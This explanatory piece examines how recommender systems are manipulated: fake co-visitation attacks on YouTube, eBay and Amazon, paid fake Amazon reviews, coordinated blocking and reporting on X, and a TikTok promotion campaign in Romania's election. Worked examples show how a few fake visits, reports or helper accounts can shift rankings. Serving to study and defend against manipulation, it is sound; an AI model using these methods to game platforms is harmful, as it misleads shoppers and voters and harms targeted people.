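*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes three weeks of attacks on five live websites. The attacks targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which appear beside a product or video. An attacker can change such a list by repeatedly opening two pages one after the other, without rating or reviewing anything. Some sites count visits from people who have no account.

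### How joint visits become a ranked list

The site records a joint visit, or co-visitation, when somebody opens the pages of two items in the same browser session. Ranking items by joint visits alone would work badly, because a bestseller collects some with almost everything. So the site also takes account of how popular the two items are:

similarity(i, j) = wᵢⱼ / f(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of joint visits, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the total visits to each item. In the method YouTube published in 2010, f is the product of the two totals. In Amazon's method, from 2003, it is the square root of that product. The site then lists the items most similar to the one on the page. At the time of the experiments, YouTube usually listed 20, eBay five and Amazon four.

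Suppose the shopkeeper from the first section wants the kettle to appear on the page of a popular toaster, where the list has three places. The toaster's own total affects every candidate equally, so under YouTube's formula only the ratio of joint visits to the candidate's total matters. With invented numbers:

| Item | Joint visits with the toaster | Total visits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread bin | 400 | 8,000 | 0.050 |
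| Teapot | 150 | 5,000 | 0.030 |
| Mugs | 60 | 3,000 | 0.020 |
| The shopkeeper's kettle | 2 | 500 | 0.004 |

A script now opens the toaster and kettle pages together nine times. This raises the kettle's joint visits to 11 and its total visits to 509. Its ratio is now 0.0216, which puts it ahead of the mugs. After 25 such visits the ratio is 27/525, or 0.051, and the kettle heads the list, above a bread bin with 400 genuine joint visits. Amazon's formula gives obscure items less of an advantage. With the same starting numbers, the kettle would need 24 fake visits to get onto the list and 109 to head it. YouTube also left out videos with very few views, so an attacker might first have to raise a new video's view count to the minimum.

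Demoting an item takes more work because the attacker can't delete genuine joint visits. To push the mugs off the list, the shopkeeper has to lift the fourth-place item above them, and to remove the bread bin, he or she has to lift the teapot, the mugs and the fourth-place item above it.

A site will notice if one visitor opens pages all day, so the attacker has a limited number of fake visits and must decide where to spend them. A popular page reaches more people but usually costs more, since the items already on its list tend to have many joint visits with it. Yang and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem:

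choose pages to maximise Σ aⱼpⱼ, while keeping Σ aⱼmⱼ ≤ m

Here aⱼ is 1 if the attacker chooses page j and 0 if not, pⱼ is the chance that a random visitor opens page j, mⱼ is the number of fake visits page j requires, and m is the total budget of fake visits. In a simulated shop with 100,000 items, this method reached more visitors than choosing pages at random or starting with the most popular ones.

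The calculation needs each item's total visits. YouTube displayed these, but eBay and Amazon did not, so for those sites the attack program estimated them from public details such as the number of reviews. It then halved its estimates if the promoted item appeared on a list earlier than expected, and doubled them if the item failed to appear. In the simulation, an attacker who could see only the recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew everything.

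### Three weeks on live sites

The team ran its attacks from a single computer against YouTube, eBay, Amazon, the restaurant guide Yelp, and LinkedIn. On each site it picked 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote. A service costing about $10 a month made the visits seem to come from more than 100 places around the world. The program varied the time between visits and kept YouTube videos playing for about three minutes so the views would be more likely to count. The recommendation lists took a day or two to change.

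On YouTube, the attack succeeded on more than half of the pages the program chose, for both promotion and demotion. Each promoted video appeared, on average, on the lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views, or only about 3,000 each. The researchers had restricted themselves to videos with 500 to 10,000 views because more popular ones needed more fake visits than their computer could produce. Those views accumulated before the attack, so the promoted video may have reached far fewer people during those three weeks.

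The other sites were harder to manipulate. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the team created ten fake accounts, but the attack still worked on a smaller share of the chosen pages than on YouTube. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden visit totals. On Amazon, they could track only slow-selling goods, because once an item had sold about five times within a certain period, Amazon replaced the list of viewed items with one based on purchases. The team excluded such pages from its results. On Yelp, promoted restaurants appeared in the lists of more than 20 others on average, although some entries could not be displaced, perhaps because their owners had paid for the space. On LinkedIn, where the team used five real accounts, each promoted person gained about 15 appearances.

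Yang and colleagues write that they knew of no way to get such results without affecting the real recommenders. They kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies. To test YouTube's personalised recommendations, they registered 25 accounts of their own to use as the victims. In their discussion of ethics, they consider the risk to the companies and to users who saw the promoted items, but do not mention the owners of the randomly chosen videos, goods and restaurants they demoted.

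Their proposed countermeasures mostly make the attack slower or less precise. A site can hide its visit totals or show only a range. In the simulation, bands of 2,000 reduced the effect by about 40 percent. A site can also require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software, after, say, ten page visits in five minutes. None of the five sites did this, and attackers can use software or cheap labour to solve the puzzles. If a site gave more weight to registered users and limited how much each one could add to any pair of items, the attacker would have to create many fake accounts, which the site could look for. The team also suggested watching for obscure items that suddenly gain many joint visits, but it had no dated records to test this.

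These results are almost ten years old, and the sites have changed since. Google researchers had already described a more complex deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. Gong later studied attacks on such systems with Huang, Mu and colleagues in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021). The live tests showed that one computer could alter the lists of five large companies for weeks, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone bought anything because of the changes.

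### Reviews for a refund

Yang and colleagues excluded purchase-based lists because an attacker would have to buy the goods. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that many Amazon sellers do pay for purchases. The study is also the first chapter of He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

The trade took place in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020 the researchers found about 23 active groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day, though many people and sellers belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted the groups, but they soon reappeared.

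A seller posts a picture of the product and arranges the deal by private message. The seller tells the reviewer which words to type into Amazon's search box and how to recognise the product, rather than sending a link, which Amazon might detect. The reviewer buys it at full price, posts a five-star review and receives a refund through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, sellers also offered an extra payment, on average $6.24. Sellers encourage long reviews with photographs and, according to a 2021 version of He and colleagues' paper, typically ask reviewers to wait ten days before posting. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase".

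Unlike the fake raters in the MovieLens experiments, these reviewers are real people with genuine shopping histories, so a filter that looks for fake profiles may miss them. The method also gives Amazon a record of someone searching for, say, "toilet paper holder" and choosing this product, which may raise its rank in later searches.

To buy a review of a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a seller refunds the $25 and also covers about $1.64 in sales tax and $0.73 in PayPal fees. Amazon takes 8 percent commission in some categories, so the seller gets back $23 of the purchase price. The seller therefore loses $4.37 in cash plus a product that cost $15 to make, or about $19.40 in total. A genuine sale earns $23 − $15 = $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If a better-made product costs $20 to make and also sells for $25, the review costs about $24.40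 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

Cheap goods with a large markup gain the most from fake reviews. He et al. estimate that some sellers need only about one extra sale per review to break even. A seller would rarely buy one-star reviews for a competitor, probably because the seller would have to pay the competitor's full price and the lost sales would also benefit many other shops.

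### Sales during a campaign

Research assistants joined the groups and identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. The team tracked these products on Amazon, along with 2,714 competitors. The products came from many categories, and few belonged to well-known brands. Most were neither new nor badly rated. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competitors, and only 94 were in their first month on the site. Some of these high ratings may have come from earlier campaigns that the researchers did not see.

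Once recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The weekly average of new ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Average sales rose from about 16 units to 20, including the reviewers' own purchases. Products also moved up Amazon's search results. The team's regression implies that a product's position number fell by about a third, so a product in 120th place would move to about 80th. This gain lasted much longer than the rise in ratings.

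Sellers often also cut their prices slightly and bought more advertising when they recruited reviewers, so the reviews alone may not explain the extra sales. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted many reviews at once, without its usual delay. Sellers who happened to start recruiting around then got little for their money, although they had behaved much like the others. The researchers used them as a comparison group to separate the effect of the reviews from that of the price cuts and advertising.

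The team measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which number 1 is the bestseller. Products whose fake reviews were deleted sold worse than before, with their rank number rising by about 22 percent. Products whose fake reviews stayed up had a rank number 31 percent lower than those products. The margin of error runs from about 14 to 45 percent because the comparison group contained only 48 products after the team matched similar ones. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the United States. The calculation removes changes that affected all products in a given week, but a surge in demand for particular goods could still distort it. However, Amazon mainly deleted reviews by certain reviewers, not reviews of certain products, and the difference disappeared when the team repeated the calculation with false purge dates.

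### After the campaign

Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless or even useful. A good new product is hard to sell without reviews, and a seller who expects happy customers has more reason to buy the first few. Fake reviews would then work like advertising, and a high rating would still indicate a good product. This happens under certain conditions in a 2006 model by the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas, cited by He and colleagues.

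This does not seem to be the usual case, because the products did not keep earning high ratings after the campaign. Ratings and sales began to fall within a week or two, and average ratings ended up lower than when the sellers started recruiting reviewers. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. Part of that rise may have occurred because fake five-star reviews no longer diluted the genuine ones, but this cannot explain why average ratings fell below their starting level. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, whose sellers have the best excuse for buying reviews, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after recruitment stopped.

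The researchers also trained a program to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The later reviews more often contained words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money". This modest evidence fits the idea that buyers had expected something better.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23 percent on other products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photographs and longer text than the rest. An ordinary reader would probably find such reviews more convincing, so Amazon seems to have had a fairly good idea of what to look for. But it took more than 100 days on average to delete them. The median delay was 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted only six. By then the seller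 had benefited, and the product's search position stayed high even after the reviews were gone. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could make the practice unprofitable by lowering a product in its search results when it deletes the product's fake reviews.

Nobody knows how many of the reviews were fake, and the researchers could not see reviews that Amazon blocked before they appeared, so the 43 percent is not a detection rate. The removal counts that companies publish have the same problem. A company can count only the fakes it finds, so a higher count may mean that its filters have improved or that more people are writing fake reviews. Amazon says that in 2019 it spent over $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people to reduce fraud and abuse, but those figures measure effort rather than results.

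### From a fake review to a worse purchase

Falling ratings suggest that shoppers regretted their purchases, but they do not show what those shoppers would have bought otherwise. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, tested this in an experiment that the British consumer group Which? helped to design. They had 10,000 people, chosen to represent the UK population, browse a site resembling Amazon. The rules gave participants a reason to choose as they would with their own money. Each product category had five products, including one of inferior and one of superior quality, so the researchers knew which choice was a mistake, which is rarely possible on a real shopping site.

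Fake reviews made people more likely to choose lower-quality products. The researchers estimate that shoppers lost about 12 cents of value for every dollar they spent. The effect was smaller among people who distrust reviews and larger among those who often shop online. Robert Metcalfe, one of the economists, said in Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) that this is roughly the opposite of what most economists would expect. He attributes this to frequent Amazon users shopping faster and trusting the site more.

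Some participants received a short lesson about fake reviews, which reduced the loss by 44 percent, to about 7 cents. A lesson given just before shopping may work better than one read months earlier. The 12-cent loss is specific to this experiment. A real shop offers far more than five products, and the loss depends on how often fake reviews promote an inferior product and how much worse that product is than the alternatives.

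*Misinformation and Mistrust* estimates how fake reviews affect Amazon's whole marketplace. Its researchers observed which products' sellers bought fake reviews, surveyed shoppers about how common they thought such reviews were, and used both in a model of what people buy. In the model, fake reviews lower consumers' welfare, mostly by misinforming them and so leading them to worse purchases. They also move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harm Amazon. He and colleagues had left open whether Amazon might profit from tolerating the trade. The model suggests that a marketplace can earn commission on the extra sales and still lose more in the long run, but this result depends on assumptions about how shoppers form their beliefs.

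### Rules and enforcement

In the United States, a rule specifically on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It allows the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to seek penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six prohibited practices, which include writing, buying or selling fake reviews, even AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. Star ratings without text count as reviews. The Facebook sellers' offer of a refund for five stars clearly falls under these bans. It is less certain that the rule covers fake visits of the kind Yang and colleagues generated, because its ban on buying or selling fake views concerns signals of influence on social media.

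The FTC took its first public step under the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters mentioned companies that paid employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family, and reviews by people who had never used the product. On 11 May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service for alleged violations of the rule and other laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. In October the FTC (2026) announced a lawsuit over fake reviews and deceptive advertising in an alleged government-impersonation scheme.

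In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, the largest sum so far, to settle FTC allegations (China Money Network, *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims*, 2026). The agency accused Shein of selecting positive reviews for its site and suppressing or deleting critical ones, and cited the reviews rule among others. Removing genuine criticism inflates the ratings shoppers see, as do false reviews like those the Facebook sellers planted. The payment also covers claims about late deliveries, poor customer service and the origin of cotton. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that Shein admits no liability. A federal judge still has to approve the order.

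In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a company that allegedly sold businesses an AI tool for generating customer reviews. Rytr settled, but the FTC later reopened the matter and cancelled its order, which DLA Piper (2025) calls an exceptionally rare move.

Penalties of this size would easily outweigh the profit from a $19 review, but only if the agency can find the seller and collect. He and colleagues found US trademark records for about 70 percent of the products in their sample, and 84 percent of those belonged to sellers in China. The marketplace is easier to reach, but none of the six American bans requires a marketplace to look for fakes planted by others. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and it also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition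 and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, without first going to court.

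## Coordinated blocking and reporting on X

Users of a social network can unfollow, mute, block or report an author, and the ranking software treats these actions as engagement signals. Using them to damage an author costs almost nothing, whereas a seller on Amazon who wants to damage a rival with fake reviews usually has to buy the rival's product first. In April 2023, a public register of software flaws listed the coordinated use of these actions on Twitter as a vulnerability. Twitter, which renamed itself X that July, replied that it had designed the software to work this way.

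### A disputed vulnerability

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of its recommendation code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The next day Federico Andres Lois, a developer in Argentina, posted a complaint there that the code "allows for coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". If enough accounts blocked, muted, reported or unfollowed the same person, Twitter would recommend that person's posts less often. According to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023), Lois would normally have reported such a flaw privately but thought too many people already knew about this one.

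The complaint soon led to an entry in CVE, the register of publicly known software flaws that the non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE does not reveal who submitted the entry. CVE-2023-29218, as it is numbered, describes attackers who reduce a target's "reputation score" by arranging for many accounts to send negative signals about it. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

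That number comes from a checklist filled in by analysts at NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds scores to the register's entries. They judged that the attack works over the internet, is simple, and requires neither special access nor a mistake by the victim. They recorded no damage to confidentiality or integrity and high damage to availability, as they might for an attack that knocks a website offline. This attack fits better as a demotion attack on integrity, since the feed still loads but ranks one person's posts too low. The checklist also has no question about how many accounts the attacker needs, so we can learn little from the score about how hard the attack is or how much of their audience a victim would lose.

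The entry also claims that people exploited the flaw against real targets in March and April 2023. The evidence for this is thin and includes no measurement of anyone's reach before and after an attack. The two references that NIST's analysts classified were Lois's post and the code. CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023) adds that a user called "el gato malo" wrote on the same day as Lois's post that armies of bots and activists were crushing accounts in this way. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, asked who was behind the bots and offered a million dollars "if convicted".

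On 2 June 2023 MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added Twitter's reply. The company said that letting people unfollow, mute, block and report, and letting those actions affect the ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". Lois had not claimed that the programmers made a mistake, so the dispute is about whether a feature that works as designed can also be a security flaw when many accounts use it together.

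The attack's potential effect depends on whether the software keeps one score for the whole account or assesses the account separately for each viewer. X's guide to the 2023 code lists a component called tweepcred, which calculates users' reputation with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The CVE entry doesn't name tweepcred or any other component. But if blocks from strangers lower an account-wide score, the victim's posts can rank lower for all viewers.

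### From predicted reactions to a score

X also scores each post separately for each viewer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the 2023 score was a weighted sum of predicted reactions, like LinkedIn's, but with negative weights for unwelcome reactions. According to the marketing company PostEverywhere, the 2023 weights were 0.5 for a like, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

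In January 2026 X published a new version of its recommendation algorithm. PPC Land (2026) reports that X had removed all its hand-designed features. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, now uses a viewer's past activity to predict 15 reactions to each post, including "not interested", block, mute and report. One researcher told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that the old score used actual likes and the new one uses predicted likes. But Narayanan describes the old formula as also using predictions, so the larger change seems to be in how X makes them.

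X withheld the new weights in January "for security reasons", then published them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
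| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose the model gives a certain viewer a 10 percent chance of liking a post, a 1 percent chance of replying and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. Leaving out all other reactions, the score is:

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234 ≈ +0.077

If the chance of a report rises to 5 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the score becomes:

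0.05 + 0.05 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.10 − 0.117 = −0.017

The total turns negative once the chance of a report passes about 1 in 2,340. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that X then rescales negative totals to a narrow range just above zero. The post ranks below every post with a non-negative total, so this viewer will probably never see it.

The example's result depends on the weights, which X keeps changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports that by about the end of November the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72, while those for blocks, mutes and reports were the same as in August. If a reply is still worth 5, the second score would now be about +0.004, and the post would be just above the bottom band. Reach also isn't proportional to score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied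 paying subscribers' scores by two to four, and Narayanan warned that their reach could have grown by less or more than that, depending on the viewer and the post.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. It doesn't count how many people have already liked or reported the post. Soon after the August release, people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to explain the mistake.

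The report weight is so large because reports are rare. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. If the ratio were exactly a thousandth, as in the first calculation above, predicted reports would subtract a little under half of what predicted likes add (0.0234 against 0.05). With a weight of −1, they would hardly affect the ranking.

The 468-to-1 ratio between the weights of a report and a like still matters for a viewer who is fairly likely to report the post. A 1 percent chance of a report subtracts 2.34 points from the post's score, while a certain like adds only 0.5.

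According to Antipov, X's comments give two further reasons why mass reporting is not a simple way to destroy someone's reach. A negative reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave like the person who reacted, and it counts towards the ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. Reports from members of a chat group who opened the post through a shared link should therefore not have the same effect. Social Media Today writes that the penalties apply only to the viewer who reacted, but this seems too strong, because X itself says that similar viewers are affected.

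### How mass reporting could still work

A group using this route could open accounts that follow the target and the same people the target's real followers follow. The target's posts then appear in these accounts' home feeds, and the accounts report them. If X trains on these reactions, the model learns that people with this kind of history tend to report this author. The MovieLens fakes worked similarly, since they had to resemble a viewer before they could influence what she saw.

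Reports are rare, which explains their large weight but could also make them easy to fake. Suppose 100,000 viewers of one type have seen an author's posts, and 10,000 of them liked a post and ten reported one, the same rates as in the first calculation. If forty fake accounts of the same type then report the author, the report rate rises to 50 in 100,040, or about 0.0005. If the model learned that rate exactly, the forty accounts would push the author's posts to the bottom of the feed for all viewers of this type. To double the like rate from 10 to 20 percent, an attacker would need 12,500 fake accounts, and the score would rise by only 0.05.

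A real model's predictions would probably change much less. The model learns from many authors at once, so forty reports may have no noticeable effect, and X may discard reactions from suspicious accounts. Nobody outside the company has measured the effect.

Reports could also do harm through moderation. X has a separate system that labels posts and accounts, such as for spam, insults or malicious links. Some labelled posts stay visible to the author's followers but are no longer recommended to strangers. If coordinated reports helped to trigger such a label, the author would immediately lose that wider audience, whatever the formula predicted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the published formula can't rule out effects on training, moderation or other safety systems.

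X hasn't entirely abandoned real counts. Mick describes a feature that X has built but not switched on, which would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 percent if it had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X apparently regards a high ratio as a sign of negativity. The feature would be easy to attack. A post with 1,000 likes and 50 reposts would exceed that ratio after 21 more reposts, which an attacker could supply without reporting anything.

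### Bots that reply and then block

In 2025 some users complained of an attack that used blocks. In *I Was Targeted by a Hostile Crypto Spambot Swarm*, the journalist Iain Overton describes dozens of accounts with cartoon ape portraits that replied to his posts with praise for a supposed cryptocurrency trader, then immediately blocked him. Phil Magness, an economic historian who had experienced the same thing, told Overton that the blocks were meant to signal to the recommender that people disliked his posts. Overton's likes and reposts fell that week.

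Overton admits it is hard to know whether the explanation is true, and the two experts he consulted disagreed. Emma Briant, who studies information warfare, thought the goal was to suppress a journalist's posts. James Bachini, a blockchain specialist, thought it was more likely an unsolved spam problem across the whole network than a political attack. The spammers may have had a more ordinary motive for blocking, such as making it harder for the people they pestered to report them. Engagement also varies for many reasons, and Overton had no similar account to compare with his own.

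The rule that X described in 2026 would weaken such an attack if the bots found their victims by searching, because they would not have found the posts through the home feed. But X may not have had that rule in 2025. A better test would resemble the one Yang and colleagues ran on YouTube's personalised lists. Researchers could set up pairs of similar accounts of their own, have bots block one account in each pair, and compare how many people saw each account's posts.

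### Where participation becomes an attack

Negative feedback also has legitimate uses. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the high weight on it because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the software what they don't want. If X ignored blocks and reports to protect the targets of coordinated attacks, it would also ignore people trying to avoid harassment or scams.

Coordination alone isn't a good test of an attack either. Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner studied a friendlier form of coordination in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). In their scenario, fans of a little-known artist want a music service to recommend one of the artist's songs, so they add it at carefully chosen positions in playlists they already own. The service trains a transformer on playlists to predict which songs come next, so the fans are supplying training data.

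The researchers simulated this with a model released by the streaming service Deezer and a public collection of a million Spotify playlists. In one strategy, fans place the song beside a rare one in their playlists. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so a small group of fans can supply much of the data on which songs appear with it. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data, or fewer than about 100 playlists, could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, and the songs it displaced were by many different artists.

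This is data poisoning by the usual definition, but Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that it need not be adversarial. The fans are real people using their own playlists, and they presumably want to hear the song. Other artists still lose some recommendations, but that loss is thinly spread, whereas the organiser of a mass block puts the whole loss on one person.

It seems more useful to ask whether the signals are genuine. One person running forty accounts is pretending to be forty people, which is an attack even if that person sincerely dislikes the target. Forty people who each block an author after reading the author's posts give the recommender accurate information, even if a friend suggested the block. A harder case is five thousand real people who answer a call to block someone they had never come across. Each may truly want to avoid the author, but their blocks show little about how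 the author's usual audience reacts to the posts. X's home-feed rule handles this case fairly well because it leaves such blocks out of the ranking while still hiding the author from the people who made them.

A report is an accusation as well as a preference, so someone who reports a harmless post as abuse misleads the moderators, whether or not anyone else joins in.

A platform can't tell whether a report is sincere, so it has to rely on things it can observe, such as payment. El gato malo suggested to Musk that only mutes, blocks and reports from accounts with a blue check should count. This would make fake accounts more expensive, which Resnick and Sami's theorem suggests is necessary for any guarantee. But it would also ignore everyone who doesn't pay, including many people with good reasons to report someone, while a well-funded attacker could buy the checks. The same difficulty arises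 when fake accounts promote content, as in the TikTok campaign before Romania's annulled presidential election.

### Whether to publish the code

Musk argued that if the code was published, outsiders would find the mistakes. He compared Twitter to Linux, the free operating system whose users find and repair security holes. Lois's complaint, a day after the release, supports the comparison when it comes to finding flaws. The comparison is weaker for repairs, because only the company can change the software that runs the site. X's 2023 guide invited people to suggest improvements on GitHub and to send security problems to its bug bounty programme, but when CyberScoop asked about the flaw, it received a poop emoji from Twitter's press address. In August 2026 Keith Coleman, X's VP of Product, said that the company's engineers would consider code from outsiders, according to Slashdot's *X Open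 Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

The main argument on the other side comes from the company's conduct. In 2023 it held back most of the training code for the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it worried that people would use it to evade them. It also kept the weights secret for the first months of 2026. An attacker who reads the August release learns that reports have by far the largest weight and that the reporting accounts must see the post in their home feeds. The release also includes the training code for the ranking model and a smaller version that anyone can run. The smaller version is useful to an attacker because Xie and colleagues' fake profiles worked best when the attacker's model had the same design as the platform's. An attacker would still lack X's data about its users, which Narayanan says a platform can't release without violating their privacy.

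People who want to promote their own posts can also read the weights. Mick reports that in November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that according to X a labelled post earns no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that X had started withholding those points. People were begging for replies before the August release, so the release may not have caused the problem, but a weight of 20 for copying a link gives people a clear reason to ask readers to do it. The code now mentions a check for "copy link bait".

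Secrecy probably wouldn't protect X's users very much. If the CVE entry is right that attacks took place in March 2023, they came almost entirely before the official release, although some of Twitter's code had leaked earlier. People can also guess, without seeing any code, that a recommender will penalize an account that many users block. Narayanan accepts that publication carries some risk but doesn't think this justifies secrecy, because platforms can detect manipulation and make their ranking harder to manipulate. He adds that this is hard in practice for a company that has let go of so many engineers.

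The bigger weakness for defenders is that they can't check much with the code. Computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that the January release gave only a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it to audit the site. The August release is far larger, but outsiders still can't see what the live model predicts about real posts or confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

X is also testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets users download a summary of the labels that limited their visibility in the past month. Social Media Today reports that the test covers a random group of accounts at least a year old. The summary would help someone whose posts had been labelled after a wave of reports, but not someone whose predicted report rate had risen from 1 to 5 in 10,000, because that change leaves no label. X could also show authors their predicted report rate, but attackers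 could then test the attack on their own accounts.

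## TikTok and Romania's annulled presidential election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94 percent of the vote. Three weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1 percent. The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), the country's domestic intelligence agency, attributed his rise to a coordinated campaign on TikTok. If the SRI was right, this was a promotion attack with a presidential candidate as the promoted item.

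### From the first round to the rerun

The European Court of Human Rights describes the sequence of events in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), its decision on a complaint he brought. No candidate had won a majority, so Georgescu was due to face the runner-up, the pro-European centrist Elena Lasconi, in a runoff on 8 December. On 28 November President Klaus Iohannis called a meeting of the Supreme Council of National Defence to examine intelligence about the election. The Constitutional Court had meanwhile ordered a recount, and on 2 December it confirmed the first-round result. Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes on 4 December. Two days later the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) took the matter up again on its own initiative and unanimously annulled "the entire electoral process".

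The judges' reasons included that social media algorithms had promoted one candidate aggressively, that his material lacked the labels Romanian law requires on election advertising, and that this had put the other candidates at a disadvantage. He had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which the judges thought incompatible with the intelligence notes, as Dobrescu (2025) explains in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

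Romania held the election again in May 2025, after the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, a nationalist whom Georgescu supported, won the first round with 41 percent. He lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 to 53.6 percent.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers only the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The court therefore did not consider whether the intelligence about TikTok was correct.

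### How the campaign was supposed to work

The fullest official description is the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), one of the declassified files. It describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Old accounts are useful to an attacker because they look less suspicious than new ones.

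The coordination took place on Telegram, a messaging app. Organisers of a channel called @propagatorcg told subscribers which videos to share and which hashtags to add. They supplied strings of emoji to post beside Georgescu's name in comments. They also explained how to screen-record a video and alter it so that TikTok would treat the copy as original.

Some influencers endorsed Georgescu openly, while others posted seemingly neutral messages with hashtags associated with him, such as #echilibrușiverticalitate ("balance and uprightness"). The SRI reported that some influencers deliberately left off the label for paid content. This may have mattered a great deal, because TikTok then classed purely electoral posts as entertainment and showed them without its restrictions on political content. According to the SRI, TikTok heavily filtered rival candidates' posts. An unlabelled video could therefore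 reach people whom a properly labelled one could not, even without fake comments.

The last step belongs to TikTok's "For You" feed, the stream of recommended videos that users see when they open the app. The feed supposedly took the early comments and shares as signs of interest and showed the videos to more people, some of whom reacted too. TikTok doesn't publish the rules for this, so an example needs invented numbers. Suppose the feed shows each new video to 500 people, and passes it on to 5,000 more if at least 4 percent of them react. A video that interests only 2 percent gets ten reactions and goes no further. Eleven helpers who watch and comment would be enough to get it through:

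(10 + 11) / (500 + 11) = 4.1%

If the next audience is just as lukewarm, the video needs 105 helpers to pass the same test again. It needs 1,042 after an audience of 50,000, and 10,417 after one of 500,000. A few helpers can get a video started, but it soon takes far more to keep spreading one that ordinary viewers don't care for. A video that more than 4 percent of viewers like would need no help after the first round, and perhaps none at all. Coordinated engagement probably works best for material that would appeal to real viewers the feed hasn't yet reached.

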